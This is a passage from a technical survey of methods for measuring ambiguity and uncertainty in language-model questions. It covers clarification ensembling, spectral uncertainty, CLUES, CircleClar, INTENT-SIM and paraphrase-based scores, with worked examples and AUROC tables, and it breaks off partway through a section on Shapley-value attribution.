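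As a control, the researchers varied the worked examples in the prompt instead of clarifying the question. That ensemble's aleatoric term had an AUROC of only 0.536 on AmbigQA. The changes to the prompt therefore have to separate the question's possible readings.

They also ran the procedure a second time on the clarified prompts. If a clarification selects one reading, little should be left to clarify. The average ambiguity score did fall considerably on both datasets. This shows that the generator is consistent with itself, but it is weaker evidence that the generator finds every reading, because the same generator with the same instructions would probably miss the same readings twice.

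The method can also reveal ambiguities in questions not marked as ambiguous. In a school mathematics problem, John spends 6 hours boating, 3 hours swimming and 6 hours watching shows. "This was 30% of the time he spent", and he spent 40% sightseeing. If "this" means the shows, the whole trip took 20 hours and he spent 8 of them sightseeing. If it means all three activities, the trip took 50 hours and he spent 20 of them sightseeing, which is the only answer marked correct in the dataset.

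### Where the two terms mislead

The estimate leaves out any reading that the generator misses. If the generator never mentions the premiere, the ambiguity term for the film question is zero. The estimate is too high when unlikely readings get too much weight. Suppose 95% of users want the cinema date and the model knows both dates. Weighting the readings by how many users mean them gives an ambiguity of 0.20 nats, but listing each reading once, with equal weight, gives 0.69.

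Guessing can also be mistaken for ambiguity. Suppose a model guesses the date of an obscure battle and gives a different answer every time. Ten answers to each of two clarifications with the same meaning then produce 20 different dates. The total entropy of the 20 answers is ln 20, or 3.00 nats, and the average entropy for each clarification is ln 10, or 2.30 nats. The difference of 0.69 nats is the largest possible with two clarifications, even though the question is clear. Taking more samples reduces this error, but the number needed grows with the variety of the guesses.

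Discarding a clarification as invalid when every answer to it is "I don't know" has a similar side effect. This removes nonsensical readings, but also sensible ones that the model knows nothing about, so the ambiguity score depends partly on the model's knowledge. Tang and colleagues base a measure on that dependence and compare it with input clarification ensembling on models up to GPT-5.5.

The second term doesn't detect consistent errors. If a model gives the same wrong premiere date ten times, the term is zero, as semantic entropy would be. The term equals epistemic uncertainty only if ambiguity is the sole source of aleatoric uncertainty, which the researchers state as an assumption. The prompt "Name an actor who appears in the film" violates this assumption, because output variability makes the second term high even though the model isn't missing any knowledge.

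Finally, this method requires more model calls than semantic entropy. With five clarifications and ten answers for each, it needs 50 answers, plus the calls to write the clarifications and group the answers, whereas semantic entropy needs only ten answers.

### Graded similarity instead of groups

Grouping answers by meaning treats each pair as either the same or entirely different, even a pair like "1998" and "1 October 1998". In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2025) keep the clarifications but replace the groups with degrees of similarity. They call the resulting measure spectral uncertainty.

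A separate model first converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A formula called a kernel then turns the distance between two embeddings into a similarity from 0 to 1. For n answers, this gives an n × n table of similarities, which the researchers divide by n. The eigenvalues λ of this table add up to 1, so one can treat them like probabilities and compute

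H = −Σ λ ln λ,

which is the von Neumann entropy, a quantity from quantum physics. Two answers with similarity s have the eigenvalues (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. If the answers are unrelated, s is 0 and the entropy is 0.69 nats, as with two separate groups. If they are identical, it is zero. If "1998" and "1 October 1998" have a similarity of 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.33.

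As before, the entropy of all the answers pooled together is the total uncertainty, the average entropy within each clarification is the uncertainty that remains after clarifying, and the difference between them is the ambiguity. Walha and colleagues prove that this difference can't be negative for any concave measure of uncertainty, including Shannon's entropy and von Neumann's. With Shannon's entropy, their formula reduces to the original one.

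They tested the method on newer models, with GPT-4o writing up to ten clarifications per prompt. The table gives AUROCs for detecting ambiguity.

| Answering model | Test set | Semantic entropy | Input clarification ensembling | Spectral uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | AmbigQA | 0.533 | 0.635 | 0.692 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | AmbigQA | 0.461 | 0.595 | 0.604 |
| Phi-4 14B | AmbigInst | 0.606 | 0.717 | 0.864 |
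| LLaMA 4 Maverick | AmbigInst | 0.559 | 0.697 | 0.860 |

The gains on AmbigQA are modest. With three Qwen 3 models, spectral uncertainty was ahead by 0.008 and 0.036 on the smaller two and behind by 0.005 on the largest. The test used only 200 questions, so chance could explain the smaller differences. On AmbigInst, spectral uncertainty was ahead for all five models.

The AmbigInst result is harder to attribute to graded similarity. Nearly half of that dataset's prompts are requests to sort objects, and the different answers "Apple, Book, Pen" and "Pen, Book, Apple" have very similar embeddings. Walha and colleagues therefore raised the kernel's scale setting γ from 1 to 100 for this dataset, after examining how far apart the answers were. If the kernel has its usual form, exp(−γd²), two answers at a distance d of 0.4 have a similarity of 0.85 when γ is 1 and about one in ten million when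 γ is 100. At the higher setting, only very close answers count as related, which is nearly the same as sorting answers into groups. The same problem could arise for questions about dates or numbers, where embeddings may place different answers close together.

The gain in speed is clearer. On Phi-4, spectral uncertainty took 32 seconds per question and input clarification ensembling took 140, presumably because comparing embeddings is faster than having a language model group the answers. Semantic entropy took 4 seconds with ten answers and 49 seconds with 57, the average number that spectral uncertainty used. The extra answers raised semantic entropy's AUROC only from 0.533 to 0.550, so the benefit of clarifying the question does not come just from sampling more answers.

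### Scoring the readings separately from the answers

"How many patients over 18 have atopic dermatitis?" can refer to patients' age now or their age at diagnosis. A system that translates such questions into database queries may use the wrong reading, and the query will still run and return a plausible number. *Disentangling Ambiguity from Instability in Large Language Models* (Ziletti and D'Ambrosi, 2026) presents CLUES, a method developed for this problem at the drug company Bayer. CLUES also generates readings first and then answers, but it computes the ambiguity score from the readings alone.

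A language model rates the similarity of each pair of readings by judging whether they would lead to the same answer or to equivalent queries. CLUES smooths these ratings and takes the von Neumann entropy of the result. The ambiguity score doesn't use the sampled answers, so a model's wild guesses can't inflate it. It does depend on whether the rating model correctly identifies readings that have different answers.

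The second score, instability, should measure how much the answers vary once the reading is fixed. Subtracting the ambiguity score from the entropy of the whole system seems the obvious way to get it, but the two entropies come from tables of different sizes that CLUES smooths separately. The subtraction gave a negative number in 37% to 60% of cases, depending on the dataset. Ziletti and D'Ambrosi instead remove the influence of the readings from the similarity table itself:

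S = W_RR − W_RI W_II⁻¹ W_IR.

W_RR holds the similarities between answers, and W_II holds those between readings. W_IR records which reading each answer came from, and W_RI is its transpose. The instability score is the entropy of S, which is a Schur complement, a formula from matrix algebra. For normally distributed quantities, the formula gives the variance that remains in one quantity once another is known. If two such quantities each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8, the remaining variance is 1 − 0.8², or 0.36. The analogy is loose, since W_IR contains only zeros and ones and the researchers have to set negative eigenvalues of S to zero before computing the entropy. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the score is useful.

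In the first experiment, five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, answered 300 ambiguous questions from AmbigQA and 300 from SituatedQA. The datasets supplied the readings of each question. A question counted as a failure if fewer than 80% of the answers were right for the reading that produced them. Instability predicted failures with AUROCs of 0.627 and 0.641, compared with 0.550 and 0.567 for the entropy of all the answers pooled. In a similar test on 109 questions about patient records, the AUROC was 0.762 for instability and 0.600 for pooled entropy.

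The comparison favors CLUES, because success in these tests requires different answers to different readings, and pooled entropy counts that variety as uncertainty. The average hides large differences between models. On AmbigQA, instability reached 0.770 for Kimi K2 Thinking but only 0.533 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A second experiment on patient records was closer to real use. The system generated the readings itself, and only the answer to the original question counted. The advantage disappeared, with an AUROC of 0.648 for instability and 0.687 for pooled entropy, a difference that could be due to chance. Ziletti and D'Ambrosi argue that the two scores are still more useful than one because they point to different remedies. They split the 2,180 answers at the median of each score:

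| Ambiguity | Instability | Suggested action | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Answer | 1.5% |
| High | Low | Clarify the question | 3.3% |
| Low | High | Have a person review the answer | 3.8% |
| High | High | Clarify and review | 8.9% |

The last group has a quarter of the answers and 51% of the errors, but a reviewer who checked only this group would still read about eleven answers for every error found. Splitting at the median also labels half of the questions highly ambiguous, however clear they are. The experiments measured errors rather than ambiguity, so they don't show whether the high-ambiguity questions were ambiguous or whether clarifying them would have prevented the errors.

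### A third term for what clarification cannot remove

CLUES and spectral uncertainty both leave one remainder after clarification, which mixes missing knowledge with output variability. Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, separate the two by varying the model as well as the clarification. If Z is what the user meant and θ stands for the model, then

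H(q) = I(Y; Z|θ) + E[H(q(Y|Z, θ))] + I(Y; θ).

The first term, specification uncertainty, is how much a model's answer depends on the clarification, averaged over the models. The second, residual aleatoric uncertainty, is the variation left when both the clarification and the model are fixed. The third is the epistemic term of the ordinary ensemble formula. It measures disagreement between models after each model's predictions are averaged over the clarifications.

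Suppose two models give the same date for the film's cinema release, but one gives 4 November for the premiere and the other gives 5 November. Each model assigns probability 1 to its date under each reading, and the two readings are equally likely. The pooled probabilities are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, with an entropy of 1.04 nats. Specification uncertainty is 0.69, because each model splits its answers evenly between two dates. The residual term is zero, and the remaining 0.35 is epistemic. Input clarification ensembling on either model alone would give the 0.69 but would not detect the difference between the models' premiere dates.

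With a single model, the third term vanishes and the formula becomes the original one, or the spectral one if von Neumann entropy replaces Shannon entropy. Vashurin and colleagues use this to show why the remainder is not epistemic in general. A perfect model would know exactly how likely each reading is and how the answers vary under each. It would have no epistemic uncertainty, but the remainder would still be above zero whenever a clear question has more than one possible answer. Calling the remainder epistemic would wrongly suggest to developers that the model could be improved.

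They recommend asking the user when specification uncertainty is high, improving the model when epistemic uncertainty is high, and abstaining when the residual term is high. Abstaining makes sense for a question about the outcome of a coin toss, but not for a request to name an actor, where any correct name will do.

No method can make this split from prompts and answers alone. Answers that divide evenly between two options could come from a clear question about a coin toss or from an ambiguous question with one answer per reading. Distinguishing these cases requires information about what users might mean, which Vashurin and colleagues get from a generator, GPT-5.6 Luna. The estimate of specification uncertainty will be too low if the generator produces too narrow a range of readings and too high if it produces implausible ones.

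Their procedure reduces two of the errors described above. The generator writes five clarifications of an AmbigQA question independently and keeps duplicates, so a reading it is more likely to produce can appear more than once and carry more weight. Each model gives ten answers per clarification, and then every model computes the probability of every answer under every clarification. An answer that was not sampled under one clarification is therefore no longer treated as impossible there. Treating such answers as impossible had made guesses look like ambiguity. The procedure requires access to token probabilities and a great deal of computation. An ensemble of five models produces 250 answers per question before this scoring begins.

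Vashurin and colleagues tested three ensembles of small models. Two each consisted of five fine-tuned copies of one Gemma 4 model, and the third combined four different models. In one test, they took passages that answer a question, deleted the sentences containing the answer, and measured how well the scores separated the damaged passages from the intact ones. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the ensembles.

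| Score | Damaged passages | Ambiguous AmbigQA questions | Wrong answers, intact passages | Wrong answers, clear AmbigQA questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 0.77–0.79 | 0.60–0.67 | 0.55–0.66 | 0.53–0.72 |
| Residual | 0.54–0.58 | 0.51–0.54 | 0.71–0.75 | 0.72–0.81 |
| Epistemic | 0.52–0.53 | 0.44–0.55 | 0.61–0.67 | 0.54–0.68 |
| Total uncertainty without clarifications | 0.73–0.78 | 0.49–0.50 | 0.75–0.78 | 0.77–0.84 |

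Clarifying helped most on ambiguous questions, which total uncertainty without clarifications could not separate from clear ones. On damaged passages, specification uncertainty was only slightly better than total uncertainty, probably because a model that can't find the answer in the passage varies its answers anyway. Total uncertainty without clarifications was better than all three terms at finding wrong answers, so a developer who only wants to catch errors gains nothing from clarifying.

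Adding models did little to improve ambiguity detection. The four-model ensemble scored 0.60 on AmbigQA, while its members scored between 0.55 and 0.64 on their own. Specification uncertainty also worked on images. The researchers covered parts of photographs and had an image generator fill the gaps in five ways. Specification uncertainty distinguished large gaps from small ones with AUROCs of 0.66 and 0.69 on two datasets.

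The results for wrong answers cast doubt on the name of the residual term. A clear AmbigQA question should have one right answer, so its true residual uncertainty is zero. Yet the measured residual predicted errors on these questions well above chance, and better than the epistemic term did in all three ensembles. It must therefore consist largely of missing knowledge, as the older methods assumed. The three-way formula corrects the theory, but a few similar models do not disagree enough for it to count that missing knowledge in the epistemic term.

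The generator's clarifications can also contain hints about the answer. Averaging over clarified prompts raised the ensembles' accuracy by 8 to 10 percentage points on ambiguous AmbigQA questions, but also by 6 to 10 points on clear ones. Averaging over five prompts may have helped by itself. But GPT-5.6 Luna probably has much more factual knowledge than the small models that answered, and its instructions allowed it to add factual explanations. If two clarifications contain different hints, the answers can differ for reasons unrelated to what the user meant, and the ambiguity term will include that difference too.

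## Ambiguity relative to what the model knows

"Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?" has two correct answers because it could refer to either of two films. Sterling Holloway voiced the snake, Kaa, in the 1967 animated film, and Scarlett Johansson did in the 2016 one. A model that has learned both facts must choose between them or mention both, while one that has learned only one of them can't give the other answer even if the user names the film. Tang and colleagues, who use this example, argue that a measure of ambiguity should therefore depend on the model as well as the question.

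### World ambiguity and model ambiguity

They define two sets of answers to a question x:

W(x) = {y : p*(y | x) > 0}

M(x) = {y in W(x) : p(y | x) > 0}

As before, p* is the true distribution over answers and p is the model's, and answers with the same meaning count as one. The world ambiguity is the size of W(x), the set of all correct answers that the wording allows. The model ambiguity is the size of M(x), the set of those answers that the model can give. A language model gives every possible string a nonzero probability, so in practice "> 0" means "not negligible".

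| What the model has learned | Correct answers it can give | World ambiguity | Model ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both casts | Holloway, Johansson | 2 | 2 |
| Only the 1967 cast | Holloway | 2 | 1 |
| Neither cast | None | 2 | 0 |

Under these definitions, any question with several correct answers is ambiguous. World ambiguity therefore includes output variability, which Lee and colleagues designed their test for ambiguity to exclude.

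### What makes a clarification valid

Earlier methods rely on clarifications without defining them precisely. Tang and colleagues set three conditions:

- **Uniqueness.** A clarification has exactly one correct answer. "Who voiced the snake in the 1967 animated film *The Jungle Book*?" meets this condition.
- **Faithfulness.** That answer is also a correct answer to the original question. "Who voiced Mowgli in the 1967 animated film?" has one answer, but it isn't an answer to the question about the snake.
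- **Answer equivalence.** Two clarifications are equivalent if they have the same answer. Asking about "Kaa" instead of "the snake" in the 1967 film changes the wording but not the answer, so both versions belong to one class.

The researchers used these conditions to repair AmbigQA questions for their curated set. For a question about who the girl is in ZZ Top's "Legs" video, they split a rewrite about the "Eliminator girls" into three because it had three answers. For "Who made the song 'Total Eclipse of the Heart'?", they merged six rewrites into two because four had the answer Jim Steinman, the songwriter, and two had Bonnie Tyler, the singer.

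Under these conditions, each correct answer matches exactly one class of clarifications. Uniqueness and faithfulness give every class one answer in W(x), and answer equivalence ensures that no two classes share an answer. If every correct answer also has at least one valid clarification, then every correct answer has a matching class. The proof is short because the classes are defined by their answers, but the result is useful in practice because a method can start with answers, which a model produces easily, and work back to the readings behind them.

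Defining readings by their answers also allows a question with an unrelated meaning to count as a clarification. Holloway voiced Winnie the Pooh in a 1966 Disney short, so a question about that role meets all three conditions as a "clarification" of the question about the snake. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that this could happen in theory, but say it doesn't in practice because their method writes each clarification from both the question and the answer.

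### CircleClar, step by step

Their method, CircleClar, estimates M(x) by going from an answer to a clarification and back. For factual questions, it works as follows:

1. The model receives the question six times, with an instruction to list every answer that could be correct under a reasonable reading. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, merges answers with the same meaning.
2. For each candidate answer, the model rewrites the question so that the candidate would be the only correct answer. The instructions forbid naming the candidate in the rewrite unless the original question already did.
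3. The model answers each rewritten question R times, with R set to 10.
4. A candidate stays in the set if it is the single most common answer to its own clarification and makes up at least 60% of the R answers.

Suppose a model lists Holloway, Johansson and George Sanders, who in fact voiced the tiger in the 1967 film. The cycle might then go like this:

| Candidate | Clarification | Ten new answers | Share that match | Result |
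|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sterling Holloway | "Who voiced the snake in the 1967 animated film *The Jungle Book*?" | Holloway 10 | 1.0 | Keep |
| Scarlett Johansson | "Who voiced the snake in the 2016 film *The Jungle Book*?" | Johansson 8, Lupita Nyong'o 2 | 0.8 | Keep |
| George Sanders | "Who voiced the snake Kaa in Disney's first *Jungle Book* film?" | Holloway 8, Sanders 2 | 0.2 | Drop |

The estimated set has two members, so the question is ambiguous for this model. This takes 6 calls to list candidates, 3 to write clarifications and 30 to answer them, plus the calls that compare answers.

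Like semantic entropy, the check can't detect an error that the model repeats every time, such as saying that Sanders voiced the snake. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that such errors are hard to distinguish from knowledge by looking only at a model's outputs.

An unfaithful clarification could also keep a wrong candidate in the set. In step 2 the model must write a question whose only answer is the candidate, and for Sanders the easiest such question is "Who voiced the tiger in the 1967 film?" The model would answer it correctly every time, and Sanders would stay in the set, because the cycle tests whether an answer returns but not whether the clarification is still about the snake.

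### How well CircleClar recovers a model's answers

Tang and colleagues tested four models on 1,000 ambiguous AmbigQA questions, 100 questions they curated, and 96 ambiguous requests that a model had to turn into database queries (text-to-SQL). To find out which answers each model knew, they gave it the clarifications supplied with the dataset. For factual questions, they counted an answer as known if at least nine of ten replies matched it.

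Larger models knew more of the readings, but even the strongest knew considerably fewer than the AmbigQA annotations list. Part of the shortfall probably comes from errors in the annotations. For example, AmbigQA lists July 1974 as the filming date of the first *Texas Chainsaw Massacre*, but it was filmed from July to August 1973. A model that knows the correct date would appear not to know this reading.

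The researchers scored each method by F1, which combines precision (the share of the estimated answers that are in the reference set) and recall (the share of the reference set that the method finds). If the reference set contains both voice actors and a method finds only Holloway, precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67.

CircleClar had the best F1 in seven of the twelve combinations of model and dataset, but in none of the three with GPT-5.5. On the curated set with GPT-5.4 mini, its F1 was 74.1, compared with 63.9 for clarification ensembling, which the researchers adapted to produce a set of answers. With GPT-5.5 on the same set, CircleClar scored 68.9 and clarification ensembling 77.9.

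| Model | Clarification ensembling, precision | Clarification ensembling, recall | CircleClar, precision | CircleClar, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 39.8 | 83.6 | 63.5 | 79.6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 54.6 | 74.7 | 72.8 | 73.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 69.1 | 75.8 | 81.9 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.5 | 84.8 | 80.9 | 67.6 |

CircleClar helps mainly by removing wrong candidates, and GPT-5.5 proposes few of them. CircleClar can't recover an answer missing from the initial lists, even if the model would give that answer once the user named the film. Clarification ensembling starts from readings of the question instead, which may be why it found more of the answers that GPT-5.5 knew. The smallest model's recall is high partly because recall counts as 100% whenever the model knows none of the answers.

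With GPT-5.5, the strongest model, asking once for all plausible answers worked about as well as CircleClar's repeated checking. The single list had an F1 of 68.5 on the curated set, compared with 68.9 for CircleClar, and 52.0 compared with 48.6 on text-to-SQL. With GPT-5.4 mini, the single list scored only 59.4 on the curated set, while CircleClar scored 74.1. The extra computation for repeated checking therefore seems worthwhile mainly for weaker models.

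Tang and colleagues tuned the cut-off for clarification ensembling to maximize its F1 on each dataset and model, which favors it over CircleClar, whose cut-off stayed at 60% throughout. However, they also built the reference sets with the same kind of repeated answering that CircleClar uses, which may favor CircleClar.

On 100 AmbigQA questions with a single answer, CircleClar had the best F1 for three of the four models, so it generally doesn't produce extra interpretations of clear questions. For GPT-5.5, all the methods scored within two points of one another.

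### Perceived ambiguity and self-rewriting

*Aligning Language Models to Explicitly Handle Ambiguity* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024), which predates CircleClar, uses the term "perceived ambiguity" for ambiguity that depends on the model. In the paper's example, a question about a "national championship" seems ambiguous to a model with knowledge of championships in both tennis and golf, but clear to a model with knowledge of only one.

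To measure it, they have the model rewrite a question with any details needed to make it clear, or repeat it unchanged if it is clear already. They then compare how predictable the two versions are to the model. If H_i is the entropy of the model's prediction for the i-th token of a question x with N tokens, then

H(x) = (H_1 + H_2 + … + H_N) / N

information gain = H(x) − H(x′),

where x′ is the rewritten question. A gain above 0.1 counts as ambiguous. If the average entropy is 3.0 nats per token for the original and 2.3 for the rewrite, the gain is 0.7.

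This score measures the wording of the question rather than the answers, so it can drop for reasons unrelated to ambiguity. Suppose a ten-token question averages 3.0 nats, and the rewrite adds four easily predicted tokens at 0.5 nats each. If the other tokens don't change, the new average is (30 + 2) / 14 = 2.3 nats, and the gain is again 0.7, even if the added words don't clarify which meaning is intended. This may have happened when a model added "1932 novel" and "by Aldous Huxley" to a question about the number of pages in *Brave New World*. The method classed the question as ambiguous, although it was labeled unambiguous. Kim and colleagues suspect the cause was other works with the same title. The label is also doubtful, because editions differ in length.

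The opposite error occurred with "Who sings Don't Mess Around with Jim?", which AmbigQA labels ambiguous. The model added "in the 1960s", although the song came out in 1972. This invented detail produced too little gain for the question to count as ambiguous. Kim and colleagues argue that the model should treat such a question as unknown, since it lacks the relevant knowledge. A low gain alone doesn't show whether the question is clear or the model knows too little to clarify it.

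They used the score to choose training examples, not to detect ambiguity directly. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to ask for clarification on the chosen questions, then tested it on trivia questions, half of which GPT-4o had made ambiguous. Its F1 for detecting the ambiguous questions was 75.7. Training on randomly chosen questions that people had labelled ambiguous gave 72.1, and training on the labelled questions with the lowest gain gave 70.3. A model that always asked for clarification would score 66.7. These results support matching the training to what the model knows, but the improvement is modest.

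### Simulating what the user meant

Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Clarify When Necessary*, estimate ambiguity from what users might mean. Their method, INTENT-SIM, has the model write one clarifying question and answer it ten times in the user's role. The ambiguity score is the semantic entropy of these answers.

For example, a user asks how many Grammy Awards Whitney Houston has, and the model's clarifying question is whether the user means awards won or nominations. If 80% of the simulated users mean awards won and 20% mean nominations, the score is

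−(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.50 nats.

INTENT-SIM's score reflects how likely each reading is, whereas CircleClar counts rare and common readings equally. Zhang and Choi give the example "She's from Boston", where "Boston" could mean Boston, Georgia, but rarely does. A system that asked about every reading would waste the user's time. However, INTENT-SIM depends on a single clarifying question, so it misses any ambiguity that this question doesn't address.

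Zhang and Choi tested whether the score could identify prompts that the model answered wrongly but would answer better after clarification. On AmbigQA, its AUROC was 0.628 for GPT-3, 0.501 for Llama 2 7B and 0.570 for Llama 2 13B, all of which are now very old models. The entropy of the models' ordinary answers did about as well, with AUROCs of 0.625, 0.532 and 0.552.

The scores may be low partly because the models didn't know the answers to many readings. When Zhang and Choi gave every reading equal weight, a clarification raised GPT-3's accuracy on ambiguous questions from 22.7% to 40.8%, so the model still got most readings wrong even with the clarification. A score based only on what users might mean can't identify questions the model would get wrong after clarification.

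### Why older scores fall near chance

Tang and colleagues also used the size of CircleClar's answer set as an ambiguity score. They counted a question as ambiguous for a model if the model knew at least two of its answers. CircleClar had the highest AUROC overall, most clearly on the curated dataset. Most older scores were close to chance, including clarification ensembling, INTENT-SIM and a version of Kim and colleagues' measure.

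The older scores may still work for the task their developers had in mind. The test used only questions labelled ambiguous, so it measured whether a score could separate those with several known answers from those with one or none. A perfect detector of world ambiguity would rate all of them as ambiguous and have an AUROC of 0.5. The result shows that world ambiguity and model ambiguity are different targets, so a developer who needs to detect one can't substitute a score designed for the other.

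The comparison is also a weak test of perceived ambiguity as Kim and colleagues define it. Tang and colleagues replaced the average token entropy of the question with the semantic entropy of the model's answers, so the original formula might have done better or worse.

### Readings a model recognizes but cannot answer

A model may know that a reading exists without knowing its answer. Suppose a model knows that there are *Jungle Book* films from 1967 and 2016 but knows only the 1967 cast. Its model ambiguity is 1, the same as if it did not know the 2016 film existed. Tang and colleagues reason that such a model has no alternative to act on, and in one of their experimental prompts they explicitly instruct the model to answer in this situation.

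A user who means the 2016 film would then get the answer "Sterling Holloway" and have no reason to doubt it. Asking which film the user means would help little if the model then couldn't answer. But it could still say that Holloway voiced the snake in 1967 and that it doesn't know who did in 2016. The user needs that information because the question is ambiguous regardless of what the model has learned. A system with web search could also look up the missing name, but only if it kept track of the 2016 film as a possible meaning.

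Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out readings a model can recognize but not answer, and they suggest separating recognition from the ability to answer in future work. The omission begins in the first step of CircleClar, where the model lists answers rather than readings. The model can list a film whose cast it doesn't know only by guessing the cast, and the cycle is designed to remove such guesses. INTENT-SIM could still include that film, because a simulated user can ask for the 2016 film without knowing who was in it.

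A model's ordinary answers are also a poor guide to what it recognizes. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found that the same model can show quite different awareness of ambiguity depending on whether the prompt tells it to answer a question or to analyze it. Researchers could measure how often a model recognizes readings it can't answer by having it list the readings of each question without answering them, then testing which ones it answers correctly. Model ambiguity would miss the readings that the model lists but doesn't answer correctly, and the user still needs to hear about those.

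## Rewording the prompt and tracing uncertainty to its words

Methods that clarify a prompt miss any reading that the model fails to list. Rewording the prompt seems to avoid this problem, because a paraphrase doesn't have to choose a reading. For example, "When did *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* come out?" can become "On what date did *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* come out?", and the user could still mean either the premiere or the cinema release. If a model answers the two versions differently, it is sensitive to wording, but the question isn't necessarily ambiguous.

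Paraphrases of an ambiguous question can all get the same answer if the model always interprets the question the same way. Taparia and colleagues describe a possible case with Gemma 3 27B. When they asked for Walter Matthau's first movie, which could mean his first credited role or his first appearance on screen, the model kept answering *The Gangster*, whereas the dataset's answer is *The Kentuckian*.

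A model's answers to paraphrases can also differ when the original question is clear. "Which Lloyd Webber musical premiered in the US on 10th December 1993?" has only one reasonable reading. Yet the answers to five paraphrases differed, and Taparia and colleagues' method gave the question an "input uncertainty" of 0.72 instead of zero. A model that has learned a fact only weakly may change its answer when the wording changes.

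### Measuring sensitivity to wording

The forerunner of these methods is SPUQ ("sampling with perturbation for uncertainty quantification"), which Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used to expose confident mistakes. For example, GPT-3 answered "No" to "Will Jay-Z reach the age of 60 before Kendrick Lamar?" with a probability of 92%, although Jay-Z is 17 years older. Asking again in the same words would mostly repeat the error, but four paraphrases produced two "Yes" and two "No" answers.

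SPUQ computes its confidence in the original answer y₀ as

c = Σ wᵢ s(y₀, yᵢ) / Σ wᵢ,

where s is the similarity between two answers and wᵢ is the similarity between the original prompt and the i-th reworded one. Close paraphrases therefore count more than loose ones. With equal weights and exact matching, the confidence in "No" is 2/4, or 0.5. SPUQ can also change the sampling temperature, add meaningless punctuation or replace the general instructions that precede the question.

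SPUQ halved the calibration error on average across five models from 2023 or earlier, and the gains leveled off at about five reworded prompts. Its advantage looks smaller in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), which tested it on four newer models, including GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. SPUQ's average AUROC for ranking right answers above wrong ones was 0.776, compared with 0.761 for semantic entropy and 0.783 for the best sampling method.

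Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, separate sensitivity to wording from ordinary variation between samples. They convert answers to embeddings and use the law of total variance:

total variance = average variance within each paraphrase + variance between the paraphrases' averages.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, scored 1 and 0. Under one paraphrase the model gives the first answer 90% of the time, and under another only 10%. The variance within each paraphrase is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The mean scores, 0.9 and 0.1, are each 0.4 from their midpoint, so the variance between paraphrases is 0.4² = 0.16. The total variance is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25, and wording accounts for 64% of it.

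Cox and colleagues call the part of the uncertainty that comes from differences between paraphrases epistemic, because a model that had learned what a question means would answer all its paraphrases the same way. Gao and colleagues also treat this disagreement as epistemic, but Taparia and colleagues call it input ambiguity. "Epistemic" fits the Lloyd Webber question better, because looking up the musical would help and asking the user what the question means would not.

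### Paraphrases that choose a reading

A language model has to interpret a question to paraphrase it, and may settle on one reading. If it always rewrites "come out" as "open in cinemas", the ambiguity disappears before anyone measures it. If its paraphrases use different readings, each one works as a clarification.

*Detect Before You Disambiguate* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces paraphrases with small mechanical edits. A program substitutes dictionary synonyms, expands contractions, adds openings such as "According to the passage", and changes "Who" to "Which person". A second version uses the model's internal signals to choose which words to edit. The method pools the answers to the original and edited questions and scores how much they disagree. Chen and colleagues report that their edits detected ambiguity better than paraphrases written by a language model.

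The edits worked much better on questions about photographs than on AmbigQA. Across three models, the version that needs no access to the model's internals had AUROCs of 0.748 to 0.790 on the photographs, compared with 0.593 to 0.674 for semantic entropy. On AmbigQA questions with a Wikipedia passage attached, it scored 0.630 with one model but 0.501 and 0.516 with the other two.

Even mechanical edits can limit a question to one reading. Changing "Who" to "Which person" in "Who won the World Cup?" excludes teams, though the question is normally about a team. Another rule changes "When" to "At what time", which could turn a question about a date into one about the hour.

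### Three scores for three sources

The input score is one of three semantic entropies that Taparia and colleagues compute in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*:

| Score | What varies | Answers compared |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Five paraphrases of the question | The most likely answer to each |
| Knowledge | Five fine-tuned copies of the model | The most likely answer from each |
| Decoding | The random choice of tokens | Five samples from one model and one prompt |

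For the input and knowledge scores, the model uses greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token. This may partly explain why the knowledge score predicted errors on trivia questions no better than chance. The five copies differ only in the random seed used in one light pass of fine-tuning, so their most likely answers may rarely differ.

On trivia questions, the decoding score predicted errors better than the input score for the 1B version of Gemma 3, while the input score did better for the 12B and 27B versions, though there was no steady trend between them. The decoding score was much more informative with random sampling than with greedy decoding, because five greedy answers to the same prompt are identical and always have an entropy of zero.

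The three scores don't add up to a total because they can count the same uncertainty more than once. Suppose a model's sampled answers split evenly between two musicals, giving a decoding score of 0.69 nats. If small changes in wording also change its most likely answer half the time, the input score is 0.69 nats as well. The sum, 1.39 nats, is twice the largest possible entropy for two answers, because both scores measure the model's uncertainty about which musical is correct. Cox and colleagues' two parts do add up because they divide the variance of a single pool of answers.

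The input and decoding scores overlap only partly. When Taparia and colleagues grouped trivia questions as low, moderate or high on each score, the share of wrong answers rose with both, from 17% when both scores were low to 83% when both were high. But they tested only whether the scores predict errors and had no labels for ambiguity, so the results don't show that a high input score identifies questions the user should clarify.

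### Dividing ambiguity among phrases

Users can't tell from a single uncertainty score for a prompt which words to change. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (Lee, Yoon and Lee, 2026) addresses this with a method called ShaQ, which uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players who earned it together. Each player receives the average amount they add to the payoff across every order in which the players could join.

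In ShaQ, the players are ambiguous phrases, or spans. The payoff v(A) is the reduction in the entropy of the answers from clarifying the spans in a set A:

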